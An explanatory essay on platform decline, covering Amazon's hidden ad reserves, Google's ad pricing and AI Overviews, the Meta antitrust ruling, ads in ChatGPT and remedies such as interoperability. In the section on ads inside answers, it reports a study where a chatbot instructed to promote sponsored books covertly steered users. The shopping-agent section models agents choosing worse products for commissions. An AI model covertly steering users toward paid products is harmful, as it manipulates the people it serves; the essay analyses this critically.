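For years Amazon told advertisers that the winner of its ad auctions paid about a cent more than the next highest bid. In its August 2026 lawsuit over ad prices, the FTC alleges that since 2019 this has often been untrue for Amazon's main type of ad. It says Amazon has been adding a hidden charge, known inside the company as a "soft reserve". One Amazon document called it an "invented auction participant".

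Amazon agrees that soft reserves exist and describes each one as its estimate of what a placement is worth. The winning bidder pays that estimate or its own bid, whichever is lower.

PPC Land's *FTC and 22 states sue Amazon* describes a February 2024 exchange that the FTC quotes. An advertiser's chief executive asked the head of Amazon Ads whether a $5 bid would cost him $5 when his competitors were bidding between $1.50 and $2.00. He was told that the price generally depended on the next lowest bid, and he then bid $5 on every keyword. Under that rule, he would have paid about $2.01. With a soft reserve of $4, he would have paid $4, and with a soft reserve of $6, he would have paid $5.

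The FTC says Amazon advertisers paid their full bid on 4% of clicks in the autumn of 2020 and on about 80% in 2024. The California Attorney General's office, in *Attorney General Bonta Sues Amazon for Deceptive Digital Advertising Sales* (2026), puts the hidden charges at more than $20 billion. As with Google, advertisers had trouble finding the cause. The FTC says that in December 2021 Amazon effectively lifted a limit on the charges, prices jumped, and more than twenty agencies and advertisers complained. Amazon's staff drafted a reply that blamed Black Friday and Cyber Monday.

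Amazon says nobody was harmed. It reports that the average price of a click on these search ads stayed flat after inflation from 2019 to 2024, while more clicks led to sales. It also estimates that advertisers saved more than $8 billion between 2021 and 2025 because it ranked ads by relevance as well as by bid. PPC Land points out that Amazon and the FTC use different baselines. Amazon compares its prices with those of a hypothetical auction that ranks ads by bid alone, while the FTC compares them with the price that Amazon's own auction produced before the company added the charge. Both calculations could therefore be correct.

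Amazon's figures also suggest that the gap between what advertisers bid and what they paid nearly closed. Amazon says the average winning bid fell by 50% between 2019 and 2024, while the price of a click held steady. Nobody pays more than their bid, so if both averages cover the same ads, advertisers in 2019 were paying at most half of what they had bid. By 2024 they were paying nearly their full bid. Amazon says that as it got better at picking relevant ads, those ads began to win at prices "below market value", and it started to test soft reserves.

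On this evidence, advertisers got better clicks for about the same price, but Amazon kept a discount they would have received under the rules they had been told. If the FTC's figures are right, that is a milder squeeze than Google's, though no court has ruled on the figures yet. Amazon says the misleading training materials were old and seen by few people, and that its main ad-buying tool has described a bid as a maximum since 2018.

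### What 45% of the sale price pays for

Many companies that advertise on Amazon also sell there. In his January 2023 post about TikTok, Doctorow wrote that these sellers were paying Amazon more than 45% of the sale price in "junk fees". The figure combines a commission on each sale, charges for storing and delivering the goods, and advertising.

In a hypothetical example, a seller on Amazon pays $3.00 in commission, $4.50 for delivery and $1.50 for ads on a $20 kettle. These fees total $9, or 45% of the price, leaving $11 to cover the kettle and the seller's profit. If the seller used its own website instead, it would avoid the commission but still have to pay for delivery, payment processing and attracting customers. If those cost $6, selling through Amazon would cost only $3 more, and the seller may think the extra customers are worth it.

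The 45% figure is a poor measure of a squeeze because it would also rise if more sellers chose Amazon's delivery service for its quality. A fair test would compare the price of the same service over time, or with what other carriers charge. Amazon has argued that sellers are free to use other carriers and that its own service costs less than comparable ones. But sellers who want the fast-delivery badge that shoppers look for may find it hard to refuse Amazon's service, and in 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of making them buy it to get the badge.

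That accusation was part of an antitrust case, separate from the 2026 lawsuit about ads. VentureBeat's *FTC and 17 states sue Amazon for antitrust* quotes an FTC official who said that Amazon charges "sky-high fees on hundreds of thousands of online sellers". The case also concerns what happens to sellers who try to avoid those fees.

On its own website, the kettle seller could charge $17 and keep $11 after $6 of costs. According to Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, the FTC says that Amazon's contracts banned cheaper offers elsewhere until 2019, and that since 2015 Amazon has also had a system that looks for such offers. If the system finds one, the seller loses the Buy Box, the part of the product page through which most people buy. A seller who can't afford to lose those sales would charge $20 in both places, and people who never shop on Amazon would pay $3 more for the kettle. The FTC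 and the states put the total cost to American shoppers at more than $11 billion a year. Amazon says the rules protect customers' trust.

If the FTC is right, shoppers bear part of the cost of Amazon's fees, because sellers have raised their prices to cover them. The sellers still lose customers who would have bought at $17. How the two groups share the cost depends on how many shoppers would decide against buying a kettle if its price rose.

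Judge John Chun is due to hear the FTC's case against Amazon without a jury in Seattle from 29 March 2027. The two sides filed their answers to each other's final requests on 25 November 2026. The dispute over the trial date arose because a judge in California called the January start of a related trial unrealistic, according to Law360. *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing* (Knox, 2026) reports sellers' complaints that fees and policies have got worse since the FTC sued. Sellers would have reason to complain about fees in any case, so these complaints are weak evidence of whether they pay more for the same service, and that question is still open.

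### Jedi Blue

Newspapers and other websites earn money by selling ad space, often through auctions that Google runs. In the mid-2010s many of them weakened Google's advantage by adopting header bidding, which lets several ad exchanges compete for the same space at once. Facebook, which bought space on other companies' sites and apps for its advertisers, said in 2017 that it would support header bidding. In September 2018 it signed an agreement, which Google code-named Jedi Blue, to bid through Google's system.

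Texas and other states alleged that Google had bought off a dangerous rival by giving Facebook lower fees, more time to bid and other advantages, and that publishers earned less as a result. Judge Kevin Castel, in New York, dismissed this claim in September 2022. He held that the states had not plausibly alleged an illegal conspiracy, since both companies had ordinary business reasons for the deal, but he let other claims against Google continue. The European Commission closed its own investigation that December because the evidence had not confirmed its concerns.

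Jedi Blue has not been proven to be collusion, though critics of both companies often describe it that way. Publishers have a better case over Google's ordinary fees. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised both the software that publishers use to sell ad space and the exchange where they sell it. She found that the exchange had kept its cut at about 20% for years, more than it could have charged in a competitive market. This squeezed the publishers who sold space there, because they paid too much for a service they already used.

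### Fewer readers from Facebook

Publishers also want platforms to send them readers, who bring in income from ads and subscriptions. Chartbeat, which tracks visits to news sites, recorded a 48% fall in visits from Facebook during 2023, according to the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism.

In August 2023 Meta went further in Canada and blocked all news to avoid paying publishers under a new law. Early figures showed no drop in Canadians' use of Facebook. Publishers needed Facebook far more than it needed them, which is the imbalance Doctorow describes.

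But publishers had never paid for this traffic, so they were not overcharged when they lost it. Some of the decline may also reflect what users wanted, since Facebook was moving towards video at the same time. The publishers hurt most were probably those that had hired staff and changed their articles to suit Facebook while it was still sending them readers.

### When Google answers the question itself

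Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its links, often answer a question well enough that users don't need to click. In a field experiment, Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University found that the summaries cut clicks to outside websites by 39.8% on searches where they appeared, according to Seyfferth (2026) in *AI Overviews kosten laut Feldversuch 40 Prozent der Klicks*. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, adds that the researchers found no measurable improvement in how good people thought the search was or how easily they found things.

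Google has said that the clicks it still sends are of higher quality, meaning that people are less likely to come straight back. If AI summaries mostly removed pointless visits, the remaining visits should be better than average. *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) describes an updated experiment that tested this. Visitors from results pages with a summary stayed about as long as visitors from results pages without one, and were about as likely to leave at once or return to the search. The lost visits therefore seem to have been worth about as much to publishers as the ones they kept.

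Other estimates range from much smaller to much larger:

- Researchers at the University of Washington found that Wikipedia lost about 5% of its visits from search engines, according to Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*. Google disputes their way of counting visits.
- DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the UK's competition regulator that its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% in 2025. Abu-Fadel (2026) gives this figure in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*.

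The Wikipedia result covers all searches, including those with no summary. If summaries appeared on one in eight of the searches that would have led someone to Wikipedia, a 40% loss on those would reduce its total by 5%, so the two findings could both be right. DMG Media's figure is the worst case from a company that wants the regulator to act, and it can't be treated as typical of publishers.

On 1 December 2026 Google began to show website owners how many clicks they get from its AI features. It says that half of the sites that appear there daily have a higher click-through rate in those features than in search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, checked a number of sites and found that most did not, though he warns that they aren't a fair sample. Google's claim also doesn't address publishers' main complaint, because a click-through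 rate only measures how often people click a link they have seen. Publishers want to know how many people would have clicked if there had been no summary, and Wilson-Beales notes that the new reports can't show this.

Publishers can opt out of Google's AI features, but that can also lose them clicks. In *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, Southern (2026) describes a site that opted out and estimated that the features had been supplying 21% of its clicks. Its ordinary links may have gained a little afterwards. This is only one site, but it suggests why many publishers stay in a system that they say is ruining them.

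The publishers have clearly lost readers, and those whose pages are summarized still pay to produce them. It is less clear who gained. The experiment found no benefit to users. The publishers' loss would fit the narrow sense of enshittification only if Google gained, for example because people stayed on its pages and saw more ads, and neither the clicks nor the ratings measure that.

In 2025, when Mehta was deciding on remedies for Google's search monopoly, he declined to give publishers a new way to keep their work out of Google's AI products. He didn't doubt that they faced new challenges, but he had heard "no testimony from a single publisher".

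## Does competition prevent it? Google, Meta and AI assistants

If advertisers and publishers accept bad terms because they have no other way to reach people, a company with strong rivals should have to offer them better terms and treat its users better. Competition is the first of the four checks that Doctorow thinks have failed, and three markets allow a rough comparison. One American judge found a monopoly in search, another found none in social media, and several well-funded companies are competing in AI assistants.

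### Google could afford to get worse

Judge Mehta's August 2024 ruling covered two markets, general search and the text ads shown with search results. Google handled about 90% of searches in the United States in 2020. In 2021 it paid $26.3 billion to Apple, phone makers and others, largely to be the default search engine.

Mehta found that Google had used its pricing knobs to charge more for text ads than it could have in a competitive market, and that it set those prices without considering what rivals charged. He also found that a 2020 Google study had concluded the company would not lose search revenue if it made its search results significantly worse. Mehta reasoned that only a company with monopoly power could change its product without worrying that users might leave.

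Bing, with a small share of the market, got a different result from Google when it deliberately made its own search results worse, as people gradually came back less often. The two tests differed in more than the strength of competition, but we would expect this contrast if Google's users have less reason to look elsewhere.

Google's study shows what the company could have done to its users, but not that it did so. Mehta accepted that Google had the best search engine and had kept improving it. Weak competition meant Google could take value from both users and advertisers, but the court record shows that it took value mainly from advertisers.

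Both sides have appealed. According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, they jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

### Meta has to fight for people's time

The November ruling in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), by Judge Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, depended on which apps compete with Facebook and Instagram. The FTC counted only Snapchat and a small network called MeWe. Boasberg added TikTok and YouTube, which reduced Meta's share of the time people spend on these apps to about 30%. Without YouTube, the FTC's expert put Meta's share at 54%, and Boasberg thought that was still too low for a monopoly, especially as the share seemed to be falling.

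He relied heavily on evidence of what people do when an app becomes unavailable or costly to use. The economist John List, an expert witness for Meta, tracked 6,000 people's phones and paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. Those who were paid cut their use by about two thirds. List then compared each app's share of the freed time with its usual share of a person's phone use. When people were paid to avoid Facebook, Instagram's share of the freed time was four times its usual share, TikTok's was 2.7 times and YouTube's was 2.1 times. Snapchat, which the FTC considered a much closer substitute than TikTok, got 1.9 times its usual share.

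Events outside anyone's control pointed the same way:

- India banned TikTok in 2020. Nine months later, Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook, while time in a comparison group of countries hadn't changed. Their time on Instagram had risen by 150%, against about 25% in the comparison group.
- When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, Americans used Instagram 58% or 72% more than on earlier weekends, depending on who was measuring.
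- During an outage of Meta's own apps in 2021, the largest share of the extra time on other apps went to TikTok.

This is good evidence that the apps compete for people's time, but weaker evidence about enshittification, which usually happens gradually. Paying someone $4 an hour to stay away from Facebook is a much bigger change than adding one more ad to the feed, and Boasberg acknowledged that no evidence directly measured how people would respond to a slightly worse app.

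The closest evidence comes from the ad experiments, in which people who saw no ads spent 7% more time on Facebook. Meta estimated that people who downloaded TikTok spent 17–26% less. Boasberg took the small response to ads as a sign that they do little harm. But if users barely react to the number of ads, a rival can't attract many of them by showing fewer, so TikTok can compete strongly for people's time and still do little to limit Meta's ad load. The two readings are compatible. Competition on ads may be weak because most users don't mind them much, which would leave the most attached users, who get more ads, with the least protection.

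Competition cost Meta money. Meta spent around $4 billion on Reels in 2024, and TikTok estimated that the shift to Reels would cost Meta 6% of its advertising revenue in 2022, because Reels carried fewer ads than the rest of the apps. The FTC said Meta showed fewer ads there because it had real rivals only in short video. Boasberg thought the reason was that Reels was new. He pointed to Facebook's Friends tab, another new feature, which shows only friends' posts and has no ads, although the FTC's theory implies that Meta could show the most ads there.

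The ad load on Reels could settle that argument over the next few years. It should climb towards the level in the main feed, as it did with Stories, if Boasberg is right, but stay lower for as long as TikTok is strong if the FTC is. Meta had already begun to raise it by the time of the trial.

Meta's projected rate of return also rose as its apps came to resemble TikTok. Boasberg saw this as a reason to doubt that Meta's profits came from a monopoly over friends' posts. In this case, then, fierce competition for users' time did not shrink the company's profits.

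Boasberg rejected the FTC's evidence that Meta had raised its quality-adjusted price, but lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell noted that he seemed to accept the idea itself. That could help a future case, because worse quality could then count as direct evidence of monopoly at a company that charges its users nothing.

### Where the friends' posts went

As Meta's video improved, people spent less of their time on its apps looking at friends' posts. Americans spend 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at them. In the two years to January 2025, that share fell by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram, while the share spent on Reels more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram. Boasberg concluded that the apps are "primarily recommendation systems hooked onto messaging tools".

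People joined to see their friends and now mostly see strangers, but Boasberg described several causes that had little to do with enshittification. Phones and mobile data improved, so people could watch videos anywhere. Recommendation software improved too. Group chats gave people a more private place for their news, and by 2018 Facebook users were sending 63 messages for every post. Friend lists also became outdated, and a feed of people someone knew at college fifteen years ago may not be very interesting.

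Young American adults cut their time on Facebook by a quarter as TikTok spread, and Meta then launched Reels to win that time back. The FTC compared Meta to the only supermarket in town, which would compete with pet shops if it started selling pet food but would still have no rival for groceries. Boasberg replied that customers had been leaving for the pet shop before the supermarket sold any pet food.

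Still, his evidence doesn't fully answer the complaint. Facebook's experiment showed some users more or fewer of their friends' posts but didn't change everyone else's habits. If people post less because fewer friends see what they post, the effect builds up across a group of friends, so it can't be detected by changing one person's feed. Boasberg himself wrote that the changes in the apps and the new reluctance to post in public reinforced each other.

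People also told Meta in surveys that they wanted to see more of their friends. Boasberg gave more weight to how they spent their time, which is a poor guide to what they like. Competition for time favours content that takes up the most of it. A cousin's wedding photo takes ten seconds to enjoy, so an app built around such photos would lose that competition even if its users valued it highly. This may be why four rival apps ended up with nearly identical videos.

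The decline of friends' posts looks more like a response to demand than a transfer of value in the narrow sense, since Reels at first earned Meta less than the posts it displaced. Some users probably still lost out. Someone who used Facebook to follow a scattered family has more entertainment to choose from than in 2015 but sees fewer family photos, and can't find them on Meta's rivals because the family doesn't use those services.

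Meta now relies on the decline in friends' posts in court. In its appeal brief, quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026), Meta says these posts have fallen below 15% of posts in Facebook's feed and to 5% in Instagram's. The further they fall, the harder it is to argue that Meta has a monopoly on social networking among friends.

### Ads arrive in ChatGPT

The market for AI assistants is the youngest of the three. Users have several good assistants to choose from and can switch without their friends having to switch too, so if competition prevents enshittification anywhere, it should do so here.

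Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in 2024 that he considered advertising a last resort. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, only on adults in the United States who used the free version or Go, its cheapest subscription. OpenAI said that it would label ads and keep them separate from answers, that ads would not influence answers, and that advertisers would not see conversations. It also ruled out ads for people under 18 and ads near sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

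ChatGPT's ad business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported on 31 August that the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, from tens of thousands of advertisers. It said the money helps keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week. By October the ads had reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

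A billion dollars a year from a billion weekly users would give OpenAI less than a dollar per user. Meta earned nearly $18 per daily user in a single quarter. The two figures count users differently, and many ChatGPT users don't see ads, but OpenAI clearly still earns far less per user than a mature platform does.

Choosing an ad for a conversation is harder than choosing one for a search, because someone may mention a leaking roof in one message, a budget three messages later and a preference for slate after that. Ordinary software first turns the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers that represent its meaning, then looks for ads with similar numbers. A language model trained for the purpose reads the conversation and suggests ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how this model works out what the person wants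 over several turns, before an auction decides which ad appears.

All of this runs separately from the system that writes the reply. EconoTimes reports that one reason is to keep a fault in the advertising service from holding up an answer. The separation also helps OpenAI keep its promise. In the weighted score, the answer has *w* = 0, so revenue has no weight in what ChatGPT tells people, and the ad only takes up space beside it. But the separation doesn't limit how many ads OpenAI can add, and outsiders can't easily check that it will last.

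MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that, days before OpenAI's announcement, ad agencies were saying on LinkedIn that ChatGPT ads weren't getting results for them. In Doctorow's second stage, a platform offers advertisers a bargain. Either OpenAI hasn't reached that stage or the ads aren't good enough yet.

### What the rivals promised

OpenAI's competitors have made different choices:

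- Google put ads in AI Overviews in October 2024 and began testing them in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, in 2025. These ads can appear inside the AI-written answer as well as around it. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, said there were no plans for ads in its separate Gemini assistant.
- Microsoft has shown ads in its Bing chatbot, since renamed Copilot, since 2023.
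- Perplexity, an AI search company, started selling ads in late 2024 and was withdrawing them by early 2026, out of concern that they would make people doubt its answers.
- Anthropic promised in February 2026 that its assistant, Claude, would stay free of ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers. It added that it would explain its reasons if it ever had to revisit the decision.

Competition ought to produce this range, and the model in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* would lead us to expect it. A person who dislikes ads can pay OpenAI to remove them or use another assistant.

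But such a promise is easier for Anthropic to keep than for OpenAI, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and has far fewer free users to support. Each answer also costs money to produce, whereas a page on the early Facebook cost almost nothing. Some of ChatGPT's ads may therefore only cover the cost of free users, and ads that do no more than this create no attention rent under O'Reilly's narrower definition.

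Facebook promised in 2006 not to spy on its users, and Altman dropped his reluctance about ads less than two years after voicing it. Whether people can still leave will matter more than promises. An assistant that remembers years of someone's conversations, or has access to their email and calendar, is harder to give up than one they tried last week. In the lock-in condition, *S* is low today but could rise without any company making its service worse.

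### Ads inside the answer

OpenAI says it won't allow ads within its answers. In 2024 Brian Jay Tang and colleagues tested the effect of such ads by building a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its replies. They divided 179 people among a version without ads, one with unlabelled ads and one with labelled ads. Participants had trouble noticing the ads, and they rated the replies with unlabelled ads higher. When the researchers told them about the ads, participants found the ads manipulative and intrusive.

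In a larger 2026 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, about 2,000 people picked a book from an online catalogue, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot built on a leading AI model. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. On the search page, 22% of people chose a sponsored book, hardly more than chance. With a chatbot told to promote those books, 61% did. Most people didn't notice that the chatbot was steering them, and labelling the books as sponsored made no significant difference.

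Choosing a book matters less than choosing a mortgage, so people may have been easier to persuade than usual. The chatbot was also following instructions to sell, so the experiment shows what a company could do, not what any company does now. But the result gives an idea of how tempting this could be for companies, since people were nearly three times as likely to choose the same sponsored book.

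It also shows a limit of competition as a safeguard. A company loses customers for making its service worse only if they can tell. Google's advertisers blamed themselves when prices rose, and the people in Tang's experiment preferred the replies with hidden ads. People in that position have no reason to switch, however many rivals there are. Competition can still work if journalists, researchers or competitors expose the practice, but they have to be able to test the product from outside.

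### Agents that shop

An assistant that can use a web browser might also do a person's shopping. This could undermine the attention rent on a site like Amazon, because software can compare all 60 packets of baby wipes on the page instead of stopping at the first row.

Early tests were less encouraging. In 2025 Amine Allouah and colleagues built a mock shop and had AI models buy from it, while randomly varying each product's position, price, ratings and labels. The models all favoured the top row, though they preferred different columns. They were less likely to choose products tagged "sponsored" but more likely to choose those the shop endorsed, so a platform could keep its power over such agents by selling endorsements instead of ads. Newer models may shop more carefully, but a shop could also learn each model's preferences.

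The company that runs the agent also gains control over what people buy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kettle is worth 10 to a shopper and another is worth 8, and the maker of the second pays the company 3 for each sale. If the agent gives revenue no weight, it buys the first. At *w* = 1, the second kettle scores 8 + 3 = 11, so the agent buys that one. A results page would still show the better kettle a row further down, but an agent that just delivers a kettle leaves the shopper with nothing to compare it with.

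Platforms can also try to keep other companies' agents out. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser could shop on Amazon for users. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the software as an ordinary customer. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user should have the same access as the user. If Amazon's view becomes the general rule, shoppers may be able to use only the agents that each shop approves.

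Gamba and colleagues look for precedents in earlier software that was supposed to work for users, and ad-blockers are the most relevant here. Volunteers maintained EasyList, a public list of ads to block, and anyone who disagreed with it could copy and change it. In 2011 Eyeo, the company behind the popular Adblock Plus, began letting "acceptable" ads through and charging large advertisers for this.

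In 2017 a coalition that Google had co-founded published standards for unacceptable ads, and from 2019 Google's Chrome browser filtered out ads that broke them, even for users without an ad-blocker. Also in 2019, Google announced Manifest V3, a redesign of the tools that browser extensions can use. Extensions would have to give Chrome a limited number of rules in advance, and could no longer inspect and cancel each request as a page loaded. Google gave security and speed as its reasons, which had some basis, since about 90% of the blocking rules in EasyList did nothing in ordinary browsing. Developers still disagree about how much the change weakened ad-blockers. Firefox kept the older tools, and the strictest blockers still work fully there, so users who want them can switch browsers.

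Gamba and colleagues worry more about who decides what software may do than about whether it gets better. Spam filtering improved greatly while the organised groups that used to argue over its rules lost their influence. The researchers see the same pattern beginning in AI agents. Most large providers now connect their agents to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that Anthropic released in late 2024 and later gave to a foundation. Platform companies make up the foundation's governing board, and user groups have no formal place on it.

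The pattern comes from four cases that the researchers chose. A shared standard can also help users by letting them change agents without losing access to shops. Whether agents weaken the platforms will depend on who pays for the agents. An agent that earns its money from subscribers has little reason to choose a worse product, but one that earns commissions from sellers is a new platform between buyers and sellers, and it can shift value away from users in the same way.

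### Growth, cheap money and capitalism as usual

Weak competition is only one proposed cause of decline, and the three markets offer a way to compare it with the others.

Ed Zitron, a writer and publicist who covers the technology industry, blames what he calls the "rot economy", in which investors reward growth above everything else and managers damage good products to deliver it. His main example comes from emails in the Google search case. In early 2019 Google's advertising staff declared a code yellow because search revenue was falling behind target. Ben Gomes, then head of search, worried in an email that growth was all Google was thinking about. The next year Prabhakar Raghavan, who had been in charge of ads, replaced him. Zitron argued in 2024 that this change ruined Google's search results. Google denied it, saying it doesn't design search changes to benefit its ads. The emails show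 that the people responsible for quality were under pressure to deliver growth, but they don't show that the results got worse because of it.

Others blame higher interest rates. For years investors could borrow at very low rates and were willing to wait for profits. After central banks raised rates in 2022, companies had to make money from the users they had. A third explanation is that companies always charge what they can, so nothing special is going on.

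Each cause predicts a different pattern:

| Proposed cause | Google search | Meta's apps | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak competition | the worst squeeze | less squeeze after TikTok arrives | the least squeeze |
| Pressure for growth | squeeze when searches grow more slowly | squeeze when user numbers level off | little squeeze while users are still arriving |
| End of cheap capital | squeeze from about 2022 | squeeze from about 2022 | squeeze where a company can't raise money |
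| Capitalism as usual | squeeze whenever it pays | squeeze whenever it pays | squeeze whenever it pays |

The end of cheap capital is the weakest explanation. Google was already using its pricing knobs to raise ad prices by 2017, and Facebook's mobile ad load tripled between 2014 and 2022, when interest rates were near zero for most of the period. OpenAI announced about $110 billion of new investment in the same month that it started showing ads, so it wasn't short of willing investors. The theory may fit Uber and other companies that had been selling below cost, but its timing doesn't match any of the three markets here.

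Pressure for growth explains Google's case better, since searches were growing more slowly by 2018. It explains Facebook and ChatGPT less well. Facebook was still adding users worldwide while its ad load tripled, and ChatGPT's audience was still growing when it began to carry ads. Zitron could answer that investors want growing *revenue*, which they demand of every listed company and of most that hope to be listed. In that form, though, his explanation predicts a squeeze in all three markets and becomes hard to distinguish from ordinary capitalism.

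Craigslist, the American site for classified ads, is a profitable company whose owners don't demand growth. Its founder and a few others own it privately. It has strong network effects, and for years it had little serious competition in many cities. Yet it charges only for some listings, such as job ads, and leaves most of the site free and almost unchanged. An owner who wanted only profit, or who was just waiting for rivals to disappear, would probably have tried to make more money from it long ago. This is a single case, but it suggests that a platform's owners and their goals can matter as much as how many rivals it has.

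The "capitalism as usual" explanation is right about companies' motives, as Doctorow and Krugman both accept. But Google had the same motive when it halved its mobile ads in 2012 as when it raised their price in 2018, so the explanation can't account for why it did one and then the other.

The idea that platforms get worse when competition is weak fits Google well. It fits the early ads in ChatGPT fairly well, since they are separate from the answers and people can avoid them by paying or switching, but a new service would probably start with unobtrusive ads even without competition. It fits Meta only in part. Competition with TikTok improved Meta's video and cost the company billions, but no one has measured much reduction in ads as a result, and over the same period some users lost something they had joined for.

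## What each view would change, and what the changes have done

Competition helped least when users couldn't take their friends to another platform and when advertisers couldn't see why their bills had gone up. The three accounts of enshittification differ on what the main obstacle is, so they lead to different remedies. Doctorow wants people to be able to leave a platform and, while they stay, to get what they asked for. O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato want platforms to publish how they allocate attention. Economists who see the shift as ordinary pricing tend to favour competition policy, clearer terms at the start, or no intervention. Governments, mainly in the European Union, have tried versions of most of these remedies.

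### Leaving without losing your friends

Under Doctorow's right of exit, a Facebook user who moved to another service could still see her friends' posts, and they could see hers, much as someone who changes phone companies can still call everyone. The law would have to force Facebook to connect with its rivals. Facebook once built that kind of connection to Myspace for its own benefit, but now a connection would make it easier for its own users to leave.

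In the lock-in condition, interoperability lowers *S*. In the four-slot example, the user with a switching cost of 13 put up with a page worth 16. If her switching cost were zero, the company would have to match the 28 that a rival offers, so it would lower *w* from 5 to 1. She would then get 30, and the company would earn 6 instead of 12. She gains without moving, provided a decent rival exists. Doctorow also likes the rule because a regulator can enforce it easily. Anyone can check whether a departing user received her contacts, while deciding whether a feed is fair requires engineers and takes years.

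The contacts are also the difficulty, because her friends' photographs and messages would go to a company they never chose. Facebook used to let outside apps collect information about the friends of people who installed them, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million people that way. Spam is another problem. Email works across rival companies, and by most estimates nearly half of it is spam. The big providers filter so aggressively that a small new mail server can struggle to reach Gmail users, so an open network can still end up with gatekeepers.

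The EU has tried a narrow version of Doctorow's proposal. Its Digital Markets Act, which has bound the largest platforms since March 2024, requires WhatsApp and Messenger to exchange messages with rivals that ask. In November 2025 Meta announced that Europeans on WhatsApp would be able to opt in to chatting with people on two little-known apps, BirdyChat and Haiket. Signal and Threema, which have many more users, had declined to connect because they thought it would weaken their privacy protections. This is weak evidence about Doctorow's proposal, because the requirement covers messages but not the feeds on Facebook and Instagram. The law obliges the European Commission, the EU's executive, to consider extending the requirement to social networks.

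### Getting what you asked for

Doctorow's second remedy, the end-to-end rule, is named after an early internet design principle that a network should carry data from willing senders to willing receivers. Under the rule, a feed would have to deliver posts from the accounts a user follows, and an online shop would have to put a product first when someone searches for it by name. People could still ask for recommendations.

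Suppose that in the four-slot example the posts worth 10, 8, 6 and 5 come from accounts the user follows, and the posts worth 9 and 7 come from strangers.

| Feed | What fills the four slots | User value | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender, no ads | posts worth 10, 9, 8 and 7 | 34 | 0 |
| Followed accounts only, no ads | posts worth 10, 8, 6 and 5 | 29 | 0 |
| Recommender at *w* = 2 | posts worth 10 and 9; ads A and B | 24 | 10 |
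| Followed accounts only, at *w* = 2 | posts worth 10 and 8; ads A and B | 23 | 10 |

Without ads, a strict rule leaves her 5 worse off, because she loses two good posts by strangers. The rule also does nothing about ads. At *w* = 2 she is slightly worse off with it than without it, so it would need to be paired with a limit on ads or an easy way to leave. The rule would do more for a newspaper that has to pay Facebook to reach its own followers, since Facebook could no longer withhold those readers and charge the newspaper for access to them.

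Another drawback of showing every post in chronological order is that it favors whoever posts most. A shop that posts twenty times a day will push a cousin's monthly post far down the feed. The chronological feeds that researchers tested in 2020 also contained more content from untrustworthy sources.

Since August 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user. This requirement is much weaker than Doctorow's rule. TikTok's version complies by showing videos that are popular locally and worldwide. It gives followed accounts no priority and still includes ads.

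Meta offered such feeds too, but Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, complained that they were hard to find and that the apps kept switching back to the profiled feed. On 2 October 2025 an Amsterdam court gave Meta two weeks to let Dutch users make a lasting choice, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €5 million, which is about twelve minutes of Meta's current revenue. Meta appealed. People do use the option when they can find it. On X, where the chronological feed is one tap away, about a quarter of the Americans in the 2023 experiment were already using it.

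### Building the exit into the network

Mike Masnick, founder of the technology-policy site Techdirt, thinks the design of a network matters more than the intentions of whoever runs it. In *Enshittification, Despotification, and the Open Internet* (2026), he argues that Facebook was already centralised in 2011 but hadn't yet worked out how lucrative that was. A single point of control attracts companies that want more from users and governments that want more from companies. He calls the political half of this "despotification". If users keep their own data and can change provider with a click, each move to get more out of them drives some away, so a company has little reason to try.

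Masnick's main example is Bluesky, a social network built on the AT Protocol, whose developers were responding to a paper he wrote in 2019. According to Techdirt, the protocol stores a person's posts and connections in a personal repository that many apps can read and add to, so people can change apps without starting again. Masnick sits on Bluesky's board. In The UnPopulist's *How the Internet Became a Tool for Domination and Control*, a later version of his essay, he puts Bluesky's sign-ups at more than 44 million. That figure includes everyone who ever opened an account, and it is less than a tenth of the number of people who use X.

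Doctorow hasn't joined Bluesky. The writer and researcher Molly White quotes him refusing to build an audience on any service whose managers could cut him off from it. He blames venture capital, which Bluesky has taken, for the pressure to squeeze users. Masnick, who sits on Bluesky's board, agrees that his presence there doesn't make the company immune to enshittification, but he thinks its design makes it resistant.

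How resistant the network is depends on how many people use a provider other than Bluesky itself. Someone who moves to another server keeps her posts, but if nearly all her followers remain on Bluesky's own, the company could still cut her off from them. Masnick admits that networks tend to become centralised again because it's convenient. He notes that apps for reading RSS, an open format for following websites, could have dealt with information overload, but they left users to do the sorting, and most people preferred a platform that did it for them. So he wants open services to be better than closed ones, and doesn't expect people to choose them on principle.

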